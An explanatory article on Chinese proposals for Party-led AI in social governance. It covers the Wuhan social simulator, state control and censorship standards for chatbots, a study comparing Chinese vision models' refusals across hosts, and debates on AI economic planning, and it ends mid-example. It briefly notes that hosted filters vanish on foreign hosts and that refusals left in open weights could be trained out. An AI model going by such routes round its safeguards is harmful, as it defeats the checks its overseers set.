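# Chinese proposals for Party-controlled AI that would guide society, and the objections to them

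## What has been proposed, and who speaks for the Party

In October 2024 a research institute in Wuhan, in central China, released Large Social Simulator 1.0. The software recreates one district of the city as a virtual town of interacting artificial agents, using de-identified data about the district's 1.18 million people. *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), from the PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, describes the district as a place to test how such agents could model, and "eventually support", complicated decisions about society.

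The simulator is one of various Chinese proposals for artificial intelligence to help run society under the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Scholars, state-backed institutes and Party bodies have published them. Some authors want AI to help plan the economy. Others want it to steer conduct, spot trouble early, or test policies on a simulated population before officials apply them to a real one. Critics in China and abroad question whether such systems would work and what life under them would be like.

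The Party directs the government at every level, and "Party-state" refers to the two together. Social governance (社会治理) is the official term for managing public order, public services and disputes under Party direction. It includes much of what a Western reader would call local administration. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human skill at most cognitive tasks, which is roughly the definition used in *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend for it. The definition doesn't specify whose aims those are, which matters a lot when the Party would control the AI.

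### Three relations between Party, AI and society

Discussions of these proposals often fail to distinguish between the Party controlling AI, the Party using AI to guide society, and AI itself guiding society. It helps to ask in each case who sets the aim, who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

Party control of AI already exists as ordinary regulation. Chinese authorities require developers to file their algorithms with the state and label AI-generated content, two of the measures that Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai, lists in an article for the Party newspaper *People's Daily* (Chen (2026), in *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance*). These rules govern developers and their software, and could exist in a country whose officials never used AI.

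When the Party uses AI to guide society, the software informs officials and the officials act. Hannas and colleagues report that Zhu Songchun, the Wuhan institute's chief scientist, told a forum in October 2024 that the simulator would serve "social governance through early warning and analysis", including monitoring population flows. If the system predicted a dangerous crowd at a railway station, for example, an official would see the warning and decide whether to close the station, send police or do nothing. *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, a Chinese journal article on the same class of software, lists similar uses: assessing policies in advance, simulating how public opinion will move, and managing risk and cities.

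AI itself would guide society if it decided on its own to close the station and no official could overrule it, or if it chose the goals that officials carried out. Under the published proposals, the Party would control AI and use it. None of the people quoted here, including Zhu and Chen, proposes a single AI system that would rule on its own authority.

Some passages do come near it. Tang Shiqi, a dean at Peking University, said in a *People's Daily* interview that AI already takes a partial share in decisions and that decision-makers will depend on it more and more. *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* has the interview in translation, and in it Tang also insists that AI "can only be a tool of humans". The two remarks are compatible on paper. In practice an official who accepts every recommendation keeps the power to overrule and never uses it,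 so the line between using AI and being guided by it can fade without anyone proposing that it should. (Tang's own worry is a different one: the companies that own the models, and not the decision-makers, control what the AI tells them.)

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, uses stronger language. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* reports that he has described the core mission of AGI as being the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilization, and that a 2015 essay of his looks forward to a "superbrain" less narrow-minded than humanity. These hopes are about a successor to human intelligence and, as recounted there, involve no Party institution and no power of command. Huang also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

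The most explicit wording comes from foreign analysts. Hannas and colleagues write of "an AGI that governs and grows smarter by interacting with those whom it governs", and they read the Wuhan project as a move towards "total management". They have grounds for concern, since the developers they quote describe a citywide platform for "intelligent social governance". But the developers present it as a tool for governance and "forward-looking decision support", and the analysts infer that this leads to an AGI that governs.

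Officials use "controllable" (可控) in two senses. In 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for what Hannas and colleagues translate as "autonomously controllable AGI" (自主可控). The Chinese phrase usually means technology that China can build and run without depending on foreigners, though an English reader could easily take it to mean an AI that controls itself. Chen's article uses "secure and controllable" beside President Xi Jinping's demand that AI stay under human control, and there the word means that the AI obeys people. A wholly Chinese model could be controllable in the first sense even if nobody could stop it, and an obedient model that runs on imported chips would be controllable only in the second.

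### Whose word counts

Whether a proposal is Party policy depends on who wrote it and in what form. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) cites a rule of thumb from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that the authority of an official comment corresponds to its issuer's place in the hierarchy.

The most authoritative documents are those that the leadership approves collectively. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, names Party Congress reports, five-year plans and the communiqués of Central Committee meetings. A Congress report goes through about a year of drafting and several thousand suggested revisions, so its wording represents a bargain among leaders. Speeches by the top leader are also highly authoritative. Wang notes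 that under Xi, Party rules require lower bodies to check their own regulations and policies against his growing body of speeches. But a speech may set a direction without specifying how to carry it out. Xi's sentence on human control, for example, does not specify what a stop button must do or who may press it.

The State Council, China's cabinet under the premier, turns Party direction into government policy. It issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in 2017 and, in 2025, its Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "AI+" Initiative, which Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, lists among recent policy documents. These are the government's own texts, so "government-aligned" understates their status. State Council documents differ in force. Teaching slides from the University of Würzburg distinguish plans and outlines, which set goals and guiding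 ideas, from directives, which state clearly what officials may or may not do. Goals in plans do have effects. After 2017, several ministries and the governments of Beijing, Shanghai and other places issued their own AI policies. But a goal in a plan is weaker evidence that any particular system exists or will be built.

It is harder to tell whether an article in a Party journal represents the Party's position, because one journal publishes several kinds of author. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is published twice a month directly under the Central Committee, according to State Media Monitor's *Qiushi* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Official Journal Falls in Line with Xi Jinping's Cult* ranks it as the most authoritative publication of the Party's central authorities. Many of its contributors are ministers or provincial leaders. *Study Times* belongs to the Central Party School,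 which trains officials, and explains Party directives to them. Its authors range from leading Party theorists to think-tank fellows, judging by the examples on the paper's page in *Original Source*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Foreign readers have drawn too much from *Study Times* before. In CECC's *CASS Scholar* (2005), a United States government commission on China concluded that the views in a *Study Times* article by a news media researcher could fairly stand for the Party's, after seeing that the *People's Daily* website had reprinted it. But *Study Times* has also printed a direct rebuttal of another Party publication over whether "class struggle" still mattered, as Andrea Chen reported for the *South China Morning Post* in *Abandoning 'class struggle' central to China's achievements, paper says*, and the two publications can't both have been giving the Party line. An article's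 byline is a better guide to its authority than the newspaper that printed it. An unsigned *People's Daily* editorial represents the newspaper and through it the Central Committee, whereas a piece by an individual scholar on its theory page has much less authority. Chen Zhimin's article is signed, but it is still good evidence of the official line because most of its weight comes from the passages of Xi that he quotes.

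A state laboratory's announcement carries even less authority. According to Peking University's *PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Wuhan institute is "an independent legal entity" that the city government approved and Peking University leads. So "government-aligned" here means that the institute has official permission, a supportive local government and research aims that fit the state's priorities. It can't commit the city, let alone the Central Committee, to using what it builds. Hannas and colleagues cite a 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China as confirmation of state backing. The passage they quote calls for realistic simulated environments and a way to assess how credible the simulated data are. This shows that the state will pay for this type of research, but the passage doesn't mention Wuhan or governing a population.

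The last level is the professor's article. Nearly all Chinese professors work for state universities and publish within political limits. Some also hold administrative or Party-linked posts, as Chen does: he is a university vice-president and a fellow at a centre for the study of Xi's thought. At this level, "aligned" may mean only that an editor found the argument acceptable.

### How a scholar's idea becomes policy

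Officials don't have to carry out what a scholar proposes in an essay, but the proposal can become policy, and the process is partly visible. Wang describes an internal system of restricted documents, the *neibu* (内部), in which officials and invited scholars argue more freely than they can in public. When leaders reach agreement there, they choose a fixed phrase, a *tifa* (提法), and release it through the propaganda system. Officials then repeat it word for word to show loyalty.

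In Wang's example, air force theorists wrote of building a "world-class air force" some years before Xi called for a "world-class military" in 2016, and the next Party Congress report adopted the phrase. Wang thinks the theorists' work was very likely the source. For an AI proposal, the comparable sign would be its central phrase appearing unchanged in a Central Committee document or a Congress report. More articles by the same professor or more frequent use of the phrase in newspapers would not be comparable.

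Ideas also reach leaders through lectures. The Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, holds study sessions with 80 minutes of lecturing, 30 minutes of questions and discussion, and ten minutes of closing remarks, usually from the general secretary. A staff office of the Party picks the topic, and preparation can take months. Xi has cut the number of scholars who lecture and brought in more officials, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), which leaves less room for outside ideas than before. China's legislature has its own lecture series. In 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu told its Standing Committee, among other things, that general AI was still at a starting stage and that AI could bring problems such as a loss of control over security (Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). The lecture is not evidence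 that the legislators agreed with him.

### What censorship, translation and publicity hide

The same system limits what outsiders can know. The frank argument happens in the *neibu*, and a Central Party School vice-president wrote in 2018 that internal publication was his scholars' most important way of advising leaders. An influential AI proposal might therefore never appear in public, and the lack of a published call for a ruling AI is weak evidence of what people have suggested in private. Wang adds that foreign access to archives and policy institutions has shrunk under Xi, and a 2021 data law restricts what can leave the country.

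Censorship affects published views unevenly. Chinese experts rarely voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and some repeat messages on instruction. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that they have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership hasn't settled its view. It also argues that their warnings about AI are unlikely to be a show for foreigners, since most were speeches and articles in Chinese for audiences in China. That seems right, but the argument works less well for endorsements. A scholar who praises Party leadership of AI might believe it or might only be saying what is expected, and readers can't tell which from the text alone.

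Translation can erase distinctions that matter. In 2013 the Party changed its description of the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive", and Party outlets explained at length why the new word was more accurate. A loose translation or machine summary could render both words as "important" and lose the policy change. The risk is at least as great with a word like "controllable".

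Publicity, by contrast, tends to overstate the work. The PKU-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence announced its simulator under a Chinese headline saying that *Science* magazine had reported a Chinese team's AGI breakthrough, and in the text Zhu says "we are rehearsing the future". Yet in the same announcement the institute says that the simulator covers a single urban setting and has not reached the "civilization" stage of Zhu's plan. An institute that depends on official support has good reason to describe its software in terms of social governance, whether or not any official has used it to make a decision.

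## How the Party would hold AI under one authority

Party leadership of AI is the Party's power to set aims and rules for AI developers and their systems, and to decide what those systems may output. Several bodies share that power. Some give orders, some distribute funding, and one decides which chatbots developers may release to the public. Officials well below the Politburo work out most of the details.

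### Who can order, fund and forbid

The Politburo sets the aims. In April 2025 Xi urged its members to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, as translated in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025). Xi also called for AI software and hardware that China controls itself. Every official has to take such statements seriously, but government bodies have to act on them, for instance by paying for data centres or taking chatbots offline.

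The State Council can direct every ministry and provincial government. In August 2025 it sent all of them a ten-year plan for AI, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus for short, and told the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning ministry, to coordinate the work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) steers manufacturers. Other ministries pay for research, and a laboratory that depends on public money can usually tell what its funders want without a formal order. The science and education ministries, together with the city of Beijing, backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is also the chief scientist of the Wuhan institute.

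The power to forbid lies mainly with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This government agency is also, under another name, the office of a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) lists the organisation under both names among its issuers. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it must file its algorithm and go through a security assessment. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes this as a pre-approval system that keeps politically unacceptable models from reaching users. A standards committee, TC260, sets the requirements a model must meet. It works under the regulator and the State Administration for Market Regulation.

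Local governments have money, data and thousands of offices that might buy AI. Anhui province has offered subsidies, some worth millions of dollars, to winners of an AI competition who settle there. Shenzhen publishes lists of tasks its departments want AI to do. The fifth list, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）*, has 50 government uses. One is an assistant that would give advice at any hour to about 500,000 parties to labour disputes, and to their representatives. It would also help officials monitor risky cases and supervise hearings.

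Private companies are at the end of this chain. The state can refuse them permits, subsidise them, buy from them and write the standards they must meet. A company that wants permits and government customers therefore has good reason to anticipate what officials want, even though none of these powers amounts to telling Alibaba which model to build next.

### AI Plus and the government office

AI Plus covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Its targets are for use of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, using other programs. By 2035 China is to have "fully entered" the stage of an intelligent economy and society, but this goal has no numerical target.

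The two percentages are imprecise because the plan doesn't specify whether they refer to people, households, companies or tasks. The State Council's Chinese text (2025) is vaguer than the English translation, as it adds 等 ("and the like") after devices and agents. Ryan and colleagues paraphrase the 2027 target as 70% of key economic and governance *areas* using such technology, which is a different measure.

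For social governance, the State Council wants AI used in public-security early warning, law enforcement, disaster relief and "command and decision-making". It also wants "AI social experiments" carried out "in depth", but doesn't explain what they would involve. The only sentence on Party leadership, near the end, requires it throughout the initiative but creates no office or procedure. Ryan and colleagues take this sentence to mean that the Party's authority reaches from strategy down to technical implementation, which may well be the intention. They also write that AI Plus requires content systems to amplify "positive energy" and suppress harmful information, but the State Council's text has no such passage.

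The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues in the same direction. *数字政府2.0* (2026), a slide deck from Alibaba's cloud business that the Fujian provincial government has put on its website, quotes the plan as calling for closer links between AI and industry, culture, public welfare and social governance, and for China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI applications. The quoted passage has no figures. It introduces a sales pitch for government software, so at least one large company has read the plan as a business opportunity.

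Instructions for officials are much more specific. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the planning ministry, list thirteen uses. Offices may use a model to answer the public's questions, draft documents, sort incoming calls, or check drone and camera footage for faults and "anomalous behavior". They may also use one to rehearse an emergency plan or assess whether a policy has worked. For general tasks such as drafting, officials should use only models that developers have filed with the regulator. For specialised work such as law enforcement, they may train a model on their own data.

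The guidelines also centralise government AI. Provinces may run models and computing power for the offices beneath them, and each must build one platform for its government models. Counties should "in principle" use what the level above provides instead of building their own. The guidelines also tell officials to avoid "model silos", redundant systems and forced use.

The guidelines give AI a "supportive" role. Interfaces must warn of the model's limits, and offices that use a model to serve the public must have a process for reviewing its output, which can include checks by staff. These requirements write into administrative rules the position that AI should inform officials, who make the decisions. But the guidelines also encourage offices to try agents, which are harder to reconcile with that position. Two months later, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT),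 a state think tank, published a report on agents with Peking University, *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025). It defines a government agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings, make decisions independently (独立决策), call on tools and carry out tasks. These decisions may be only small steps, such as choosing which database to search, but if they include granting permits, the agent's role is more than supportive.

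### How political content gets into a model

Chinese rules apply to language models at three stages. A model first learns from an enormous body of text. Engineers then adjust it with selected examples and ratings of its answers. Once it is in service, other software can check what users type and what the model returns.

The main legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 2023. Ryan and colleagues group them with earlier laws and regulations under which providers must find and then limit or delete anything that undermines the state's power, upsets public order or damages China's image. Providers must also follow "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism. Words like "harmony" are too vague for engineers to apply directly, so the standards committee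 has turned the requirement into tests.

These are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect in November 2025. The 5% and 90% limits below are from its main clauses, and the remaining figures come from Ryan and colleagues' account of the standard and its appendix.

| Stage | What the developer checks | Pass mark |
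|---|---|---|
| Data source | Share of "illegal and unhealthy" content in a random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5% |
| Training data | At least 4,000 items, sampled by hand | At least 96% acceptable |
| Model's answers | A random test of 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Forbidden questions | Share that the model declines | At least 95% |
| Ordinary questions | Share that the model declines | Below 5% |

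A website or data set that fails the first check is excluded. The rest is filtered by keyword, by classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or by hand. Then people write and label examples for the "safety" stage of training. They must know the relevant laws and pass an assessment, and another person must approve each example. The developer retrains the model on these examples and tests it again after every update.

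The standard lists 31 risks. Many, such as terrorism, obscenity, racism and leaks of personal data, would be familiar to a safety team anywhere, but the largest group is content that violates core socialist values. Fudan University and a state standards institute have published test questions for the standard, and Ryan and colleagues quote some from the socialist values group. One is "How can citizens criticise government policy without breaking the law?" Another is about how to plan a peaceful demonstration.

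The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a model can pass while one answer in ten contains a listed risk, which filters then have to catch. The standard also limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses whenever China comes up. This gives the company an incentive to train the model to give acceptable answers, which users are less likely to notice than refusals.

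Chinese engineers who spoke anonymously to the news outlet Initium Media compared censorship to Whac-a-Mole, because users keep inventing new euphemisms. When someone asked Baidu's Ernie Bot to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a veiled reference to Xi, it ended the conversation. The rules are a burden, but they have also created a market in which Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship software to smaller companies. Even with this software, Ryan and colleagues concluded from more than 100 job advertisements for online censors, the work still depends on human judgement.

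The companies also helped to write the standard. Its drafters include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, alongside a research institute of the police ministry. It is uncertain how strictly the standard is enforced. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated it, doubts in *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* whether companies rushing to release new models will pay much attention to such standards.

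### Testing the models with pictures

Ryan and colleagues tested whether models' behaviour reflects the rules. They collected 200 images, most of them on twelve subjects likely to trigger censorship, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement) and the Party's leaders. Three smaller groups served as controls. The team asked each model to describe every image and explain its likely context or significance, in English, in the Simplified Chinese used on the mainland and in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. They ran each test three times.

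The Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5V and DeepSeek VL2. The team compared them with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accessed Qwen and GLM through two hosts each, companies that run the models on their computers, with one based in the United States and the other in Singapore. Comparing results between hosts was the most informative part of the study.

Qwen answered fewer than 30% of the prompts with politically sensitive images through Alibaba's own cloud service in Singapore. It usually returned an error message about "inappropriate content" instead. Through an American host, the same model answered 98% of the prompts in English, 80% in Simplified Chinese and 65% in Traditional Chinese. GLM answered almost every prompt on the American host, but on its developer's service it answered none about Party leaders or Uyghur protests and fewer than 30%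 on several other subjects.

So most of the refusals came from filters that the developers' services put around the models. When Qwen ran on a foreign computer, the remaining refusals probably came from the model itself, since it declined in ordinary sentences and did so more often in Chinese. Alibaba's filter was also crude, blocking 15% of a control group made up mainly of protests unconnected with China, including Black Lives Matter marches and the Indian farmers' protest of 2020.

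Ernie and DeepSeek answered nearly every prompt, so counting refusals alone would have shown little censorship in them, and the team also counted words in the answers. Shown pictures of Tiananmen, all four Chinese models tended to leave out terms such as "crackdown" and "reform", and Ernie, GLM and Qwen wrote about order and unity. The language of the question could change the answer completely. When the team asked in English about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London, Ernie mentioned the group's persecution, but in Simplified Chinese it warned the user to resist "the infiltration of cults".

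The word counts are weaker evidence than the refusals. A model may leave out "Beijing" because it doesn't recognise the square, and Ryan and colleagues accept that this could explain some of the results for DeepSeek, the least capable of the four. ChatGPT also used a lot of cautious language. The instructions told each model its own name and developer, which may have made the Chinese models respond more cautiously. No test used a service confirmed to be running in mainland China, where most users are. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study. None of this explains the gap between hosts, because that comparison used the same model.

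### The ideological case for Party leadership

The rules and tests are based on the assumption that the Party should decide what AI may say, and Party theorists have tried to justify it. *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), published on the front page of *Study Times*, makes a Marxist argument. Zhang Donggang is the Party secretary of Renmin University in Beijing, so he writes with more authority than an ordinary professor, but he published the essay under his own name, not the Party's.

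His argument starts from Marx's idea that changes in how a society produces things force changes in its "superstructure", which includes its ideas and institutions. Zhang sees AI as a leap in production and a form of "general intellect", Marx's term for the social knowledge that goes into machines. Philosophy and the social sciences belong to the superstructure, so they have to change with AI. Scholars must now study how people deal with algorithms, for instance, and can use new methods such as simulating a society. Zhang argues that these fields should also lead AI's development so that it serves "Chinese modernization".

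Someone could accept every step but the last and still ask why the guidance should come from one party's scholarship, since competing schools of thought could also shape AI. Zhang seems to answer that China needs an "autonomous knowledge system" with its own concepts, but this assumes that the Party decides what belongs in it.

The essay is more concrete about control over scholars than about control over AI. Zhang describes algorithms that would check whether research complies with academic norms, rate its originality and measure its influence. The results could be collected in an "academic growth file" on each researcher. He sees this as a way to stop work being judged by the journal that published it. It would also give university administrators a continuous record of each researcher's work. He worries, though, that dependence on algorithms could weaken researchers' independence, and he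 wants AI's role to stay "under control".

Introvigne (2026), writing for the Catholic news agency ZENIT, reads the essay as the Party setting out a position in which it remains the final judge of truth and ethics. He notes that the essay leaves out surveillance, one of several dangers that Pope Leo XIV raised in an encyclical on AI at about the same time. Introvigne is too quick to treat a long essay in *Study Times* as the Party's own position, since the newspaper publishes such varied material. But he is right about the omission, which is odd because the essay has a passage on the risks of AI.

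Li Shenglong, a professor at the Central Party School, argues that AI is developing faster than the law and that nobody can say who is responsible when an automated decision goes wrong. His article, *Building an Artificial Intelligence Governance System with Chinese Characteristics*, appeared in the Party theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao* in 2025. It proposes "top-level design": national legislation, a platform for safety regulation, and the "new-type whole-nation system", in which the state combines ministries, laboratories and companies behind a national goal. Companies would set up independent ethics bodies, and the public could comment.

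Much of this would suit any country whose regulators can't keep up. Li argues for coordination but doesn't show that it requires one-party rule. Others assume that it does. *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* (Yang, 2024) lists upholding Party leadership first among the means of developing AI according to Xi's thought, ahead of putting the people at the centre and improving institutions.

### How unified is it?

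A unified system would need agreement on what AI is for. Johnson argues that China's leaders have settled on AGI, though this isn't obvious. He traces the aim from the 2017 national plan, which lists theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics, through a series of local programmes. Beijing's 2023 measures call for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia held a competition in the same year with more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui drew over 300 teams. In 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divides AGI into five subfields, including brain-inspired intelligence. In Johnson's view, AGI became a national goal with AI Plus.

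He argues that China's leaders want both frontier research and diffusion, meaning the spread of useful AI through the economy. The more common view is that they mostly want diffusion. Applications, he says, bring growth and make the Party more legitimate, and frontier research gives China a capability that foreigners can't withhold.

The wording of AI Plus gives Johnson less support than he suggests. It never mentions AGI, and its numerical targets are for agents and devices (connected cars, phones, robots, home appliances and wearables). Johnson infers a national goal of AGI by treating agents and large models as "applied AGI", his own phrase. He finds the same ambition in a 2018 speech by Xi, though he grants that Xi didn't use the term.

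The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes any large model with many uses. Beijing's measures have the phrase in their title, but many of their commitments are for computing power, data sets and research on large models. A competition for "general AI" applications in Inner Mongolia may have had nothing to do with AI that matches the human mind.

Still, some of Johnson's evidence is hard to explain unless the leadership has some interest in AGI. The institute that Beijing set up in 2020 has the task of building agents with the core cognitive abilities of people, and AI Plus backs basic research along several technical paths. The stronger forms of the diffusion view are therefore probably wrong. But the leadership has set national deadlines for adoption while only funding research on AGI, which would be strange if AGI were the centre of the plan. A State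 Council or Central Committee document that set a target for AGI by name would be much stronger evidence for Johnson's view than another local competition.

Even if everyone agreed on aims, getting them to act together would still be a problem. Li, who wants a strong central design, admits that governance is "fragmented" between departments, local governments and companies. By December 2023 provincial and local governments had deployed more than 50 large models, according to the translators' summary of CAICT's *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*. The later warnings about silos and duplicate systems look like a response to this.

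Part of the cause is how Chinese administration works. A county bureau normally answers to the county government rather than the ministry in its field, so a ministry's instructions go through local leaders with other priorities. Ministries' responsibilities also overlap. Eight bodies jointly issued the plan for AI in manufacturing, and they want three to five general models in use there, not one. A joint document may be a sign of good coordination, and the public record contains much clearer evidence of overlapping responsibilities than of conflict between ministries.

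Provinces compete more openly, but mostly to meet the centre's goals sooner. Guangdong has its own leading group for AI and robots, whose office published a list of "AI+" applications, *人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）* (2025), four months before AI Plus came out. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, set higher targets than the national ones. *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims to pass 70% in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and to exceed 80% in 2027. The city's next five-year plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划* (2026), returns to the national target of 90% for 2030 but adds a local one, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. The provinces are in a sense obeying the centre, but because each wants its own industry and applications, the likely result is many separate systems.

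Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty for central control. Their developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can then run or retrain the model. AI Plus strongly promotes open source and even encourages universities to give course credit for contributing. Ryan and colleagues reply that such models are open only within limits the state sets, because they must pass the political tests before release. They add that cheap open models also help others build tools for censorship and surveillance.

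In one experiment, GLM refused whole subjects on its developer's service but almost nothing on an American host, which suggests that the filter was part of the developer's service. Qwen was still somewhat reluctant to answer elsewhere, but anyone with the weights can try to train that out. A company in China that builds a public chatbot on the same weights must still file it with the regulator and take responsibility for its output. The regulator has no such power over a foreign company or someone running the model privately at home.

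## Planning the economy with AI

China's rules on chatbots leave companies free to decide what to make and how much to charge for it. Some Chinese scholars have asked whether AI could take over part of those decisions, and whether a planned economy might then succeed where the Soviet one failed. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought in 2018 that it might. He made his case in a short essay for the WorldPost, a joint publication of the Berggruen Institute and the *Washington Post*. It has four steps:

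1. If private companies own AI, robots will replace workers and the owners will keep the gains. The result will be mass unemployment and a "super-rich oligopoly of data billionaires".
2. The companies won't correct this themselves, because they answer to their shareholders and Western law protects private property above all else.
3. AI can allocate resources by analysing huge amounts of data and adjusting through feedback, so a society no longer has to rely on market signals.
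4. The state should therefore own the core AI platforms, and a planned economy "that actually works could at last be achievable".

If Feng is right about wealth and unemployment, the gains from AI will have to be shared out, but a government could do that through taxes and leave the market alone. The economist Xu Chenggang (2018) rejects AI planning in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* ("Artificial Intelligence, the Industrial Revolution and Institutions"), but he also fears that automation will put many people out of work. He agrees in principle with Bill Gates's suggestion of taxing robots to support them.

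The case for planning depends on the claim about data, which Feng asserts in a few sentences without explaining who would collect the data or how a planner would use them to decide how many tons of steel to order. He argues separately for state ownership on the grounds that advanced AI is dangerous, comparing it to nuclear and biochemical weapons, from which he says only "a strong and stable state" can protect society. That might justify taking AI away from companies, but it is no reason to think the state could use it to run an economy.

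Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, made a similar prediction about data. Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?* quotes a speech in which he expected the planned economy to grow over the next three decades. He said data would be like an X-ray or CT machine for the world economy and might let people "find the invisible hand of the market". Ma was making a forecast, not proposing a policy, and he left the theory for others to work out. The article, from an American free-market institute, replies that records of past deals can't predict what people will want, which is too strong because retailers routinely forecast demand from past sales. Economists have argued about its other objection, which concerns prices, for a century.

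### The calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist government couldn't plan rationally, because it would have no prices for machines, land or raw materials. Suppose it can build a dam with a lot of concrete and few workers, or with less concrete and more workers. To compare the two methods, it has to measure concrete and labor in the same unit, which money prices make possible. But if the state owns every quarry and every dam, nobody buys or sells such things, so they have no market price.

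Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, gave a well-known socialist reply in 1936. Earlier economists had shown that the prices in a balanced socialist economy could be found by solving a set of simultaneous equations. Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises, and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice. Lange proposed that a planning board find the prices by trial and error. It would announce prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus until supply and demand matched. People would still choose what to buy and where to work.

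Lange returned to the question three decades later in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device of the "preelectronic age", slow and prone to booms and slumps.

Lange didn't want to abolish the market, though. He thought some economic processes would be too complex for any computer, and that shops already distributed consumer goods well enough. A computer might forecast what people would buy, but the market would have to confirm it. He trusted planning more for long-term investment, because present prices can't reflect demand that the investment itself will create. He gave the example of the television industry, which created the demand for television sets.

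By the time Lange wrote this, Hayek's main objection had shifted from the difficulty of solving equations to the difficulty of getting the information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) grants that for a planner with all the relevant information the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", but argues that no planner could have it. One shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows of an unused machine. Such knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Statisticians lose much of it when they lump together goods that differ in place or quality.

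Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a source of tin dries up, the price of tin rises and its users economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads through the economy even though hardly anyone knows, or needs to know, what started it.

Mises's followers make a stronger claim than Hayek. The economist Joseph Salerno, quoted in Mises Wire, argues that without market prices no one could allocate resources economically, even with "literally all the knowledge in the world." Hayek thought a fully informed planner could do so by giving each resource a numerical value. Lange describes how to calculate such values, which he calls shadow prices, from a plan's goals and limits. Salerno's claim therefore seems too strong if "all the knowledge" includes what people want. Getting that knowledge is the harder problem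 for a planner.

Even people who have the knowledge may not want to share it. Hayek touches on this when he writes that others can use what a person knows only if they leave the decision to him or have his "active coöperation". A factory manager who knows how much steel he needs may have a reason to give the planner a different figure. Planning therefore involves three separate problems: computing the plan, obtaining the knowledge for it, and giving people a reason to report truthfully.

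### A plan for two goods

Imagine an economy that makes only steel and coal. Steelworks burn coal, and mines need steel for rails and supports.

| | To make one unit of steel | To make one unit of coal |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Coal used | 0.4 | 0.1 |

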